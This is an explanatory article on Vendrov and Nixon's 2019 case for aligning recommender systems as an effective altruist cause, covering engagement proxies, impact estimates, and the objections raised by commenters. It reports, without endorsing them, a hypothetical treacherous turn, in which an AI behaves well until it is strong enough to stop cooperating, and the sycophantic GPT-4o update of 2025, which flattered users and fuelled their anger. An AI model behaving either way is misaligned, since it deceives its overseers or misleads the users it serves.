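# Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 case for aligning recommender systems as an effective altruist cause

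## What the post argued and proposed in May 2019

A recommender system is software that narrows a large number of items, such as posts or videos, to the few that a user sees. Examples include the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix. On 7 May 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that making these systems serve what users value was one of the best causes open to effective altruists, particularly those who could write software or design products. They expected this work to benefit users directly and to help with AGI alignment, which means making artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level or greater ability) act as people intend. The post later won one of the forum's prizes.

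Effective altruists use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out where a given amount of money or working time does the most good. They call the problems they consider devoting money or careers to "cause areas"; examples include global health, factory farming and risks from AI. Comparing such different problems requires a common unit. Vendrov and Nixon used the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or an equivalent amount of wellbeing. Two years at half of full health make one QALY, and so does a 1% gain in wellbeing for a hundred people over a year. The second calculation matters for recommender systems because they affect a great many people slightly. Vendrov and Nixon estimated the direct loss from these systems at about a million QALYs a year, but thought the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller.

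Both men worked at Google, which owns YouTube. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) lists Nixon at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) places Vendrov at Google Research that November, working on how recommenders can ask users about their tastes. The post opened with a disclaimer that the views in it were the authors' own. Vendrov and Nixon returned to the subject with three co-authors in *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021). According to a footnote in that paper, the pair's employer had kept their names off earlier versions.

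### Recommenders and engagement metrics

Large platforms build their recommendations in roughly the same way. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page the company updated in June 2026, describes the steps for short videos. The system first gathers candidates from accounts a person follows and from others that resemble what the person watched recently. A lightweight model cuts the candidates to between ten and a hundred. Other models then predict how long the person will watch each video and whether they will like or hide it. Finally, the system scores every video and puts the highest scores at the top.

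Companies usually design the score to reward an engagement metric, a measure of use such as clicks, time spent or daily active users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a company may want contented users who keep coming back for years, but has no good way to trace that outcome to one decision about one video. The company can measure clicks and time spent immediately for every item on the screen, so it uses engagement as a proxy for the goals it cannot measure in time to act on.

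The stand-in measure can go wrong, as YouTube has said of its own. YouTube's recommendations once favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and sexualized thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to favouring watch time, reasoning that people who watch more must be happier with what they find. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's 2021 history of the system, but the company kept the change. It later concluded that watch time was also an imperfect measure, because people sometimes regret what they watched.

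### The central argument

Vendrov and Nixon began by arguing that these proxies are weak. They wrote that the most popular recommenders optimize for numbers that are easy to measure and improve but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They gave no figure for the correlation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) provides some later evidence. Meta asked Facebook users how well a video matched their interests, then compared the answers with the rules of thumb it had been using to infer interest. Of the videos that the rules marked as a match, only 48.3% were matches according to the users. Meta tested its own rules rather than clicks or watch time as such, but the result fits Vendrov and Nixon's premise.

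Vendrov and Nixon next point to how hard companies work to raise these numbers, using thousands of engineers, the most advanced machine learning and a significant share of the world's computing power. A loose proxy does little damage when nobody optimizes hard for it. Someone who picks the most-watched of five videos will usually get something decent. But a system that searches millions of videos for the longest expected viewing will also find ones that hold people's attention for reasons unrelated to their worth. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director, Beaupré, gives the example of a viewer who stays to the end waiting for a payoff that never comes.

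Together, the two premises imply that what a recommender delivers can drift from what its users would want on reflection. The post also blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalization. An update in October 2021 conceded that the evidence for these harms was weak but said the main argument did not depend on them.

A small example shows the mechanism. All the figures in it are invented.

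| | Predicted watch time | Average rating a day later (1 to 5 stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Video A: a celebrity feud | 9 minutes | 2.2 |
| Video B: how to fix a leaking tap | 5 minutes | 4.4 |

Ranking by watch time puts the feud video first, while ranking by predicted later rating puts the tap video first for the same person. The company could also compromise by counting only the minutes watched by viewers who go on to give four or five stars. Suppose 20% of the feud video's viewers do so, compared with 90% of the tap video's. If happy and unhappy viewers watch for equally long, the feud video scores 1.8 minutes and the tap video 4.5.

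YouTube has described a measure of this last kind, which it calls "valued watchtime". It surveys some viewers, counts only the time they spend on videos they rate four or five stars, and uses a model to predict the answers of viewers who don't fill in a survey. YouTube was already using surveys in its recommendations before Vendrov and Nixon wrote. Fortune (2019) reported that April, citing a spokeswoman, that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through surveys. The post's picture of a homepage tuned to clicks and time spent was therefore too simple for YouTube, although rating one video is not the same as judging, on reflection, a whole evening of viewing.

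The post did not prove that strong optimization of a weak proxy ends badly, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved it for an idealized case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a machine's objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. Because resources are limited, improving the included features eventually requires reducing the others. If the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. The person ends up worse off than at any starting point if those lowest values are low enough and pushing any feature to an extreme lowers total utility.

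Their example is a content recommender. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of these four features can total at most 100, which represents finite attention and screen space. Utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the recommender instead maximizes only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can drop below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and utility drops to 14.1.

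The theorem supports Vendrov and Nixon's general reasoning more than its application to Facebook or YouTube in 2019. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, utility rises before it falls, so optimizing a weak proxy can help for quite a while, and only data could show whether a real platform has passed the peak. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. The same paper finds that a person who can revise the objective at intervals may keep gaining utility, and YouTube had revised its own objective more than once by 2019.

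### What it means to align a recommender

Vendrov and Nixon defined aligning recommender systems as any work that leads widely used ones "to align better with user values". Their central examples were the feeds and homepages of Facebook, YouTube, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram. Search engines, shopping sites and personal assistants were less central because users type in requests, which makes their intentions clearer. Alignment under this definition is a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a system counts as aligned, and Vendrov and Nixon named three ways to improve it.

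The most ambitious proposal was to serve a user's extrapolated volition, meaning what the person would want with more information and more time to deliberate. A history of YouTube gives an example, in which its author recalls spending late nights on random videos when that time could have gone into learning a language. Nobody can observe extrapolated volition directly, and the closest practical substitute is retrospective judgment, a user's considered verdict, given later, on whether what they saw was worth their time. In the comments under the post, one of its authors recommended optimizing for this judgment. Stray and colleagues later pointed to arguments from political philosophy and bioethics for trusting informed, deliberate evaluations over immediate ones. They also pointed to the many people who report watching more television than they endorse afterwards.

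Another kind of improvement was to achieve the same degree of alignment with less effort from users. Vendrov and Nixon noted that Facebook already let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but that almost nobody did so because setting up and maintaining these preferences was so tiresome. A commenter guessed that if Facebook offered a switch for turning off inflammatory political news, 99% of its users would never touch it. The commenter attributed this partly to laziness but more to mistrust, because people would worry about missing an important national story or something a close friend had shared.

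Vendrov and Nixon also wanted to lower the risk of severe harm, for instance from traumatizing or extremely manipulative content. Serving users well on average does not guarantee this, because a feed could please someone for a year and still show them one dreadful video, which would barely change the yearly average.

### Interventions

The post listed three candidate ways to bring these improvements about. One was to develop machine learning techniques that make it easier to learn from high-quality human feedback in particular. This focus matters because a technique that helps a model learn equally well from any data will also make it better at predicting clicks. Careful feedback is scarcer than clicks, but Meta's system for Facebook Reels shows one way to make more use of it. Each day, the company shows a single question about interest in a random share of viewing sessions. Engineers train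 a small model on the answers, using the main model's existing predictions as inputs, to estimate how any user would have answered about any video. Precision against the surveys rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. However, the estimate only modestly raises or lowers a video's ranking, which still uses predictions of ordinary engagement.

A second candidate was to design interfaces that convey users' preferences more fully and accurately. A thumbs-up gives one bit of information and doesn't show whether the person liked the subject, the presenter or the joke at the end. One remedy is to ask users questions, and Vendrov and colleagues worked on how to choose which question to ask. They score each possible question by its expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to increase the value of the best recommendation. Suppose a service thinks a viewer is equally likely to want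 a comedy or a documentary, and the right choice is worth 10 to the viewer and the wrong one 2. A guess yields 6 on average and a truthful answer yields 10, so the question is worth 4. Finding the best question becomes very slow when the catalogue is large, so they developed a faster method.

The remaining option was to strengthen companies' incentives to adopt better metrics, algorithms and interfaces. Individuals could use more aligned products or work for more aligned firms. Journalists could apply pressure, and governments could regulate.

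Vendrov and Nixon did not rank these options, which they said was outside the essay's scope. When a commenter asked what research they were proposing, one of them replied that there were many plausible solutions and that the pair wanted collaborators to help prioritize them and try the most promising few. Readers convinced by the post still could not tell whether it would be better to spend a year working on feedback models or on regulation.

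### Three example products

To make the goal concrete, Vendrov and Nixon sketched three products. The first was a recommender that would optimize partly for the emotional state a user wants to be in. It might use affective computing, software that detects or predicts emotion, to filter out text that reliably makes people angry. They acknowledged that this poses a problem because some anger is warranted, such as anger at genocide.

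The second product was a recommender that users could talk to. They would describe, in ordinary language, long-term goals such as getting into college, becoming fitter or spending more time with friends. The system would then adjust its recommendations slightly to support those goals, for example with more instructional videos or more insistent alerts about good social events nearby. Stating a goal once is far less work than managing a page of settings, so this design is relevant to the problem of user effort as well as to extrapolated volition.

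The third was a monthly summary. Users would see how their time had divided among politics, sports, entertainment and educational content, and set the division they would prefer the recommender to steer towards. Stray and colleagues revived the idea in 2021, but their version asks users to look over the month's recommendations, spend some time reflecting, and then rate how happy they are with them or how well they match their goals. Engineers could use these ratings to train the system, rather than having users adjust it directly.

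### What the authors asked readers to do

Vendrov and Nixon closed the post with requests to particular professions. They asked researchers, especially those inside the companies, to find out what side effects recommenders have and how to detect the harmful ones. They also wanted researchers to compare metrics, for instance by asking whether optimizing for comments does more harm than optimizing for time spent, and to try to design objectives that have the effects their designers intend.

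Vendrov and Nixon encouraged software engineers to join the teams that run these systems, because people on those teams learn how a recommender works, what its limits are and which settings can be changed. They suggested that data scientists could study how a person's behaviour changes after a given recommendation. Data scientists could also look for sequences of topics that large groups of users move through in the same way. Vendrov and Nixon thought this question was especially pressing for children and other vulnerable people.

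Vendrov and Nixon wrote that policymakers were already considering drastic steps against the harms of technology, and that researchers in the new field could give them tools to check how a system was affecting the population and to guard against specific, measurable kinds of excessive harm. Most of those tools did not yet exist.

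## How the authors estimated scale, neglectedness and solvability

Before estimating how much good the work could do, Vendrov and Nixon tried to explain why the companies that run recommenders hadn't already built better ones on their own, if doing so would help billions of people. They called their explanation a model that was almost certainly wrong, and gave about a 30% chance that it was wrong in a way that "dramatically undermines our analysis".

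### The economic model

The model begins with the efficient market hypothesis, which Vendrov and Nixon took to imply that large amounts of easy profit don't go unclaimed. At least one of three things must then be true: aligned recommenders aren't worth much money, they are extremely difficult and expensive to build, or the solution is a public good, which others can use without paying, so no single company has enough reason to fund it.

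Vendrov and Nixon attributed the neglect to a combination of difficulty and the public good problem. They thought the remaining research was too hard and risky for companies to put much money into, and that it crossed too many disciplines to attract academic funding easily. Their case depends heavily on their having ruled out another explanation, that aligned recommenders aren't worth much money. A convincing demonstration could be enough to get companies to adopt these systems if they would be profitable and nobody knows how to build them, but it won't lead to adoption if they are unprofitable.

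They therefore expected technology companies and investors to commit large amounts of money and talent once there was strong enough evidence that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. On this view, aligned recommenders will be built anyway, and outside researchers can only make that happen sooner.

Vendrov and Nixon had in mind the precedent of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning the standard way to recognize images. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes a small project. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, spent about a year training and adjusting the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, working with fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Google had not paid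 for the work, but it later bought the company the three had formed.

In Vendrov and Nixon's most optimistic case, one good paper or prototype for recommenders would take one to three person-years and bring the threshold five years closer. In their most pessimistic case, the companies were already investing enough and any extra effort would be wasted. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring the threshold three years closer.

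AlexNet is a less encouraging precedent than it appears. It depended on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and her students built between 2006 and 2009 with the help of paid online workers. ImageNet also had an annual contest, which made AlexNet's success easy to see. Recommender alignment had no such dataset or contest in 2019, and building one might take far more than three person-years. It is also unclear how many years AlexNet saved, since somebody else might have reached the same result fairly soon. Hsu notes that a Swiss laboratory had won four image recognition contests in 2011 with a similar network, although on smaller datasets.

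### The 80,000 Hours rubric

To compare aligning recommender systems with other causes, Vendrov and Nixon used a scoring system from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the value of one more person's work into three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is higher when fewer people or dollars are already devoted to the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that would be solved if the world doubled the effort devoted to it.

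The value of an extra person is roughly the scale of the problem, times the share of it that doubling the effort would solve, divided by the number of people already working on it. Because these quantities vary so widely, the rubric scores them logarithmically. Two points mean a factor of ten and one point means a factor of about 3.2, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers.

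| Score | Scale (QALYs saved a year) | Neglectedness (full-time staff) | Solvability (share solved by doubling effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% |

Scale scores go up to 16 and neglectedness scores to 12. Suppose a problem causes the loss of a million QALYs a year, has a thousand people working on it and would shrink by 10% if their number doubled. It scores 8 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, a total of 20. Doubling the workforce would save 100,000 QALYs a year, or 100 for each extra person, which is what 80,000 Hours says a total of 20 means. A total of 24 means 10,000 QALYs a year for each extra person. The organization calls these absolute figures extremely approximate and prefers to compare problems' scores with one another.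 It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the scores differ by at least four points.

### Filling in the scores

To estimate scale, Vendrov and Nixon started with the time people spend on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. Facebook's users spent about a billion hours a day there in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. These add up to a little over 2.1 billion hours a day. The post used 2.4 billion, but the difference is too small to matter here. Dividing 2.4 billion hours by 24 gives 100 million people using these services at any given moment, or 100 million user years every year.

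Vendrov and Nixon then assumed that time on an aligned recommender would be 1% better than time on an existing one. One per cent of 100 million years is a million QALYs a year, which scores 8. For someone who uses these services for an hour a day, the assumed loss equals 36 seconds of healthy life a day. The authors called 1% conservative but did not derive it from any measurement.

An example from the comments shows how much the total depends on the number of users. A commenter pointed to FB Purity, a tool for customizing Facebook, and guessed that if 100,000 of its users blocked their newsfeeds, they would spend about 10 million hours a year elsewhere. Those hours add up to about 1,140 years, so a 1% improvement in them would be worth about 11 QALYs. The same commenter doubted that QALYs from better articles could be compared with QALYs from preventing malaria.

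Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged that not all the time in their estimate comes from recommendations. A forum user, len.hoang.lnh, a mathematician who works on AI safety, estimated that 70% of YouTube views do. Applying that share to all the time in the estimate would lower the scale score by only about 0.3. He thought the post had underestimated the scale, since repeated exposure to videos also affects what people believe and do. The estimate of a million QALYs leaves out any such effects on the rest of a person's life.

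Vendrov and Nixon scored neglectedness at 6 to 8. They wrote that thousands of people worldwide worked on recommenders in some way that might improve them for users, but that probably fewer than 100 worked full-time on alignment rather than engagement. Under the rubric, the upper end fits better, because 80,000 Hours had said in an earlier announcement of changes to its method that it counted only resources people allocate with the intention of solving a problem. Work that helps by accident should instead lower the solvability score, because companies will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

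Vendrov and Nixon estimated that about 100 more people would probably solve a large part of the problem within a few years, and perhaps all of it. The solvability score in their table is more cautious. It is 6 to 7, which means solving 10 to 32% of the problem, while solving all of it would score 8.

Vendrov and Nixon scored the benefit to AGI alignment separately. They used 80,000 Hours' figure of 3 billion QALYs a year for the scale of that problem and reused the headcounts for recommenders. For solvability, they guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, because the two share several technical problems. They combined this with 80,000 Hours' estimate that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk by 1%, and arrived at a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1%.

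| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit to users | 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 7 | 20 to 23 |
| Benefit through AGI alignment | 15 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 3 | 23 to 26 |

These totals put recommenders among the most urgent problems 80,000 Hours had scored, which ranged from climate change at 20 to AI risk at 27. Robert Wiblin scored AI risk in a profile for the organization, giving it 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. AI risk has been 80,000 Hours' top problem since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025).

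Later figures hardly change the comparison. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a more recent profile, puts the risk at around 10% and 2020 spending at around $50 million, while Wiblin's profile puts them at 1 to 10% and about $10 million. The higher risk adds one point to the scale score, and the higher spending subtracts about 1.4 from the neglectedness score.

Vendrov added a note to the table saying that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The table's ranges are certainly too narrow. The authors' hundredfold uncertainty about the million QALYs could move the score four points either way, so the direct total could be anywhere from 16 to 27. The 30% chance that the economic model fails matters much less. Even if failure made the work worthless, allowing for that chance would lower the expected score by only about 0.3.

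### Two checks on the arithmetic

The following two calculations use the post's inputs to check whether its figures are consistent. Neither calculation appears in the post or its comments.

The table gives AGI alignment a solvability score of 2 to 3, but a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1% in AI risk scores 0 to 2 on the rubric. The corrected total is 21 to 25, not 23 to 26.

Vendrov and Nixon also probably should not have used 80,000 Hours' 1% at all. That figure is the share of AI risk that would disappear if the world doubled its effort on AI safety. The post's 1 to 10% is the share of AGI alignment that would be solved if recommender alignment were solved completely. Connecting the two problems requires the share of recommender alignment that doubling the effort on it would solve, which the table already gives as 10 to 32%. Multiplying this by 1 to 10% gives 0.1 to 3.2% of AGI alignment, for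 a solvability score of about 2 to 5 and a total of 23 to 28.

The top of that range is hard to believe. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on AI safety, so doubling either that number or the number working on recommender alignment would take about 100 recruits. At 3.2%, the recruits working on recommenders would do about three times as much for AGI alignment as those working on AGI alignment itself. This suggests that at least one of the post's upper estimates is too high. Vendrov and Nixon could also imagine the overlap being as low as 0.1%, which would lower the solvability score to between 0 and 1.

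The second check compares the table with the threshold model. If a small research field brings aligned recommenders three years closer, and each year is worth a million QALYs, the total gain is 3 million QALYs. The work would take between 30 person-years (ten people for three years) and 150 (thirty people for five years), so the gain is 20,000 to 100,000 QALYs per person-year. A score of 20 to 23 implies only about 100 to 3,000 QALYs per person-year.

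At the favourable ends, the threshold model gives 100,000 QALYs and the rubric about 3,200, a factor of roughly 32. Three differences multiply to produce this gap. The threshold model counts three years of benefit, while the rubric counts one. It assumes that reaching the threshold removes the entire loss, while the rubric assumes that doubling the effort removes 32% of it. It also divides by 30 person-years, while the rubric divides by 100 people.

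The threshold model gives a higher estimate mainly because it attributes everything companies do afterwards to a few researchers, and assumes that companies do it immediately. If adoption took ten years or reached only half of users, the gain would come later or be smaller. Both methods' results are proportional to the assumed 1%, so both would fall by a factor of ten if the true figure were 0.1%, and agreement between them does not make the 1% any more reliable.

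### Neglectedness and replaceability

Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection for effective altruists was that recommender alignment would happen anyway. A commenter applied this to individual careers. Someone who joins a recommender team usually takes a job someone else would have had, so the gain is only the difference between the two people. The commenter thought the issue had received so much attention that the other person would probably know about it too. A survey showing that people in these jobs were unaware of the risks, or too optimistic about them, would have changed the commenter's mind.

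len.hoang.lnh had something a little like that survey. He had talked to people in education, health care, the media, AI safety and other areas, and said that after about half an hour essentially all of them admitted to having overlooked the problem. This is weak evidence, because people who have just heard an argument for half an hour are inclined to agree with it, and most of these people did not build recommenders.

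Another commenter guessed that many employees join large technology companies hoping to improve users' lives, then drift away from that aim or come to believe that the existing metrics serve it well enough. If so, the problem may not be a lack of awareness, and a newcomer who cares about alignment could drift too. Replaceability is a stronger objection to the post's advice to join company teams than to its proposal for a new research field, where the jobs would not otherwise exist.

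### Creators who adapt

len.hoang.lnh thought the post was too optimistic about solvability. He described recommenders as working in a "Byzantine" environment, a computer science term for systems in which some participants may be hostile or deceptive. Whenever a platform changes its recommender, creators adapt to benefit from the change. If a platform began to reward high ratings from viewers, for example, creators would start asking for them, and the ratings would become less informative.

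This weakens the comparison with AlexNet. Photographs of dogs don't change in response to a better classifier, so the improvement lasts. But a recommender that satisfies users this year may need repair next year, and the company has to keep paying for the repairs. The objection doesn't rule out progress. Elsewhere on the forum, len.hoang.lnh wrote that a near-perfect recommender was far out of reach but many small changes could probably help a great deal. That fits the table's 10 to 32% better than the text's "perhaps all of it".

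### Company incentives

Several commenters doubted that research was the main obstacle. One suspected that the biggest was principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different interests. A platform, for example, chooses videos for a viewer but earns money from the viewer's time. The commenter recalled that Netflix once focused almost entirely on maximizing users' ratings of films, which made good films much easier to find. Few people seemed to notice the benefit, and Netflix switched to metrics that the commenter considered less aligned. This is one customer's recollection, but if it is right, a company already had a fairly well-aligned system and gave it up, a possibility the threshold model does not include.

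Another commenter argued that existing technology could support a switch for inflammatory political news. If companies had not built something so simple, the reason might be advertising, which pays them to keep people on the site as long as possible. Or perhaps each platform had a monopoly on its own content and faced no pressure to improve. In either case, starting new organizations might be more useful than doing more research. But a commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender pointed out that the company earns money from subscriptions, so it has a financial reason to offer something people will keep paying for, whether or not they watch more.

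Vendrov replied that a lack of research limited progress more than a lack of incentives. He cited Twitter's request for research on how to measure the "health" of its conversations and Facebook's decision to show less news. He believed that most companies would optimize for a robust, well-validated measure of alignment with users' values if one existed, even if doing so somewhat reduced short-term growth or revenue. His model for such a measure was differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how little a published statistic reveals about any one person.

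Researchers later quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* support part of this. They see "much unrealized potential" in such signals and say they can benefit platforms as well as society. But Vendrov's two examples show only that companies wanted better measures or were willing to change a feed, not that either company gave up growth for a measure of what users value.

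Other parts of Vendrov's reply count against his conclusion. He was the commenter who expected almost nobody to use the political news switch, and he concluded that it would not affect any metric the company tracked, so engineers and product managers had no incentive to add it. He also rejected the idea that platforms were monopolies, because they behaved as if they were in a "life-and-death struggle" for people's time. Companies in such a struggle would find it hard to sacrifice growth, and Vendrov thought a monopoly might do better because it could stay out of the race for attention.

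The best example for his side is YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, which he did not mention. YouTube accepted an immediate fall in views to use a measure it considered closer to what viewers wanted, but that measure still rewarded it for keeping people watching.

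## Whether the work would help align more capable AI

Vendrov and Nixon considered the likely benefit to AGI alignment the strongest argument for working on recommenders. They estimated this indirect benefit, or flow-through effect, at 1 to 10%, based on five technical problems that the two kinds of work share. They also thought researchers would learn much sooner which ideas fail on real people by working on deployed recommenders with billions of users than by using the toy environments then common in AI safety research. In those environments, an agent might move around a small grid or control a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

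### Five shared problems

Vendrov and Nixon began with robustness to adversaries, meaning that a system never fails catastrophically, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers had proposed mathematical verification, training on hostile examples and teams of friendly attackers, but nobody knew which to prioritize. Unlike a toy environment such as a grid of squares, Facebook and Google Search face real attackers, including intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to push their websites up the rankings. Some of these attackers can use espionage and undiscovered software flaws, and Vendrov and Nixon thought no company could realistically assemble an internal team as formidable. The overlap with AGI safety is only partial, because these attackers are outside the system, while much of the worry about AGI concerns what the system itself might do.

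The next problem was learning people's values from natural language. Vendrov and Nixon suspected that a shortage of human feedback would limit the alignment of most AI systems, and language carries more information per second than any other signal people can give a machine. It would take many clicks to convey "help me get fit, but don't make me feel bad about my weight". Recommender users already have goals like this, unlike a simulated robot, which has only the goal its programmer gave it. Vendrov and Nixon also speculated that language might represent values especially accurately, since people partly learn values from stories, myths and holy books.

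Even with language, careful feedback will be scarce, so systems need to learn more from what they get. Semi-supervised learning combines a few examples that people have labelled with many that they haven't. In active learning, the system also helps choose which examples people label. Suppose a platform makes ten billion recommendations a day and can collect 10,000 careful judgments of them. That is one judgment per million recommendations, so the platform should ask about those where an answer would teach it most. Recommenders let researchers test such methods at a realistic scale, on feedback of very uneven quality. Vendrov and Nixon thought that goals such as spending more time with friends might also require different methods from the simple goals used in simulators.

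Vendrov and Nixon also expected aligned systems to communicate in both directions. An AI system may need to explain its choices accurately and ask people what they really want. Researchers can try this in a conversational recommender, with people who care about the answer.

Finally, researchers need to understand human limits. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the best way to supervise AI depends on how people reason. One proposal, debate, has AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which is useful only if the judge tends to pick the right side. Vendrov and Nixon agreed and noted that recommenders hold the largest records of real human decisions and constantly test ways of combining ratings, reviews and votes. But those records belong to the companies, and they more often show what people chose than whether they chose well.

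### How the work could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon themselves raised three risks, one of which was false confidence. In 2019 the public was wary of using AI even for limited tasks such as criminal sentencing and medical decisions. If people came to see their recommenders as empathetic, transparent and reliable, they might hand over more power to AI in general. That would be dangerous if the alignment techniques stopped working above some level of capability. A more capable system might then behave well until it was strong enough to stop cooperating, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn.

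Another risk was dual use. A company that can reduce anger in a feed can also increase it, and a system that models someone's long-term goals can use them to make itself harder to give up. Organizations could also use their control over feeds to bury criticism of themselves.

Vendrov and Nixon also worried that partial alignment might produce failures that are worse and harder to detect. For example, a recommender that avoids upsetting people might suppress warranted anger and any political position that tends to cause distress. Users would see a calmer feed and could not easily tell what was missing.

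A commenter thought the post also underrated the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Much of the proposed research carries this risk, since better language understanding and learning from fewer labels make a system more useful for almost any purpose.

### Iterated amplification

Another commenter asked how the proposal compared with iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme for supervising AI on questions too hard for one person to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with it. For example, if the question is whether a viewer would later be glad to have watched a personal finance series, the copies might separately check the series' accuracy, its relevance to the viewer's income and its effect on similar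 viewers.

Vendrov replied that the two ideas were complementary, because iterated amplification was a general scheme that could be tried on recommenders. He thought the experiment "very much worth trying", because success would help users directly and any result would be evidence about whether the scheme works.

A comment on the post suggested choosing methods for recommenders partly by whether they would still work on more advanced AI. If such a method became standard in the industry, many researchers with no particular interest in safety would improve it. But if a less scalable method solved the problem slightly earlier, this might not happen. How much the work would help align more advanced AI would therefore depend on which method companies adopted, which the post left open.

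### Shah's objections

In 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that the flow-through effect was a poor reason to work on recommenders. He thought people who mainly want to help with AGI alignment would do better to work on it directly. In the comments under Vendrov and Nixon's post, he added that personal fit would rarely change this, because some kinds of AGI alignment research need the same skills.

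Shah also expected little spillover because he thought recommenders lack the core feature of the alignment problem. Alignment researchers worry about AI systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which he thought recommenders do not do.

Vendrov called this "the real crux". He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to good results. He said these recommenders could generate and carry out complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective, and that they constantly met new situations, unlike the agents in toy environments. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, and said that most systems trained by reinforcement learning seemed to repeat what had worked before. The possible exceptions were the very largest, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and OpenAI Five and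 AlphaStar, which play video games.

Shah made the stronger argument about planning. Vendrov showed that recommenders operate in a changing world, but he gave no example of one carrying out a complex new plan. A recommender can be given new videos and new users every day and still respond to them in familiar ways.

But a lack of planning matters for only some of the shared problems. Researchers could learn little from a recommender that cannot plan about an AI that schemes against its developers. They could still use it to study how people misjudge what is good for them or how to make the most of scarce feedback, since neither requires the machine to plan. For these problems, Shah's case depends on his advice to work on AGI alignment directly. This advice is a sensible default, but it would be wrong if recommenders offered evidence that researchers could not get elsewhere.

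### Where learning from human feedback developed

In practice, researchers got most of that evidence from language models. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for training the first. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers for the method. In the earliest, from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. In the other two, from 2020 and 2022, researchers trained language models to summarize text and to follow instructions. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had already applied the method to language models in September 2019, four months after Vendrov and Nixon's post.

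None of these projects used a recommender, and the method began in the kind of toy environment that Vendrov and Nixon considered too limited. Language models then provided much of what they had wanted from recommenders. Users state their goals in ordinary words, and the system can reply with clarifying questions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, so researchers no longer needed a news feed to test alignment methods at scale.

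Vendrov and Nixon were right about the value of language. Constitutional AI, which Denton and colleagues also discuss, reduces the need for individual ratings by aligning models with written principles.

### Training chatbots on user approval

The problem the post raised about weak proxies later appeared in chatbots. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

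OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data.

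OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Vendrov and Nixon had asked for much the same change in recommenders six years earlier.

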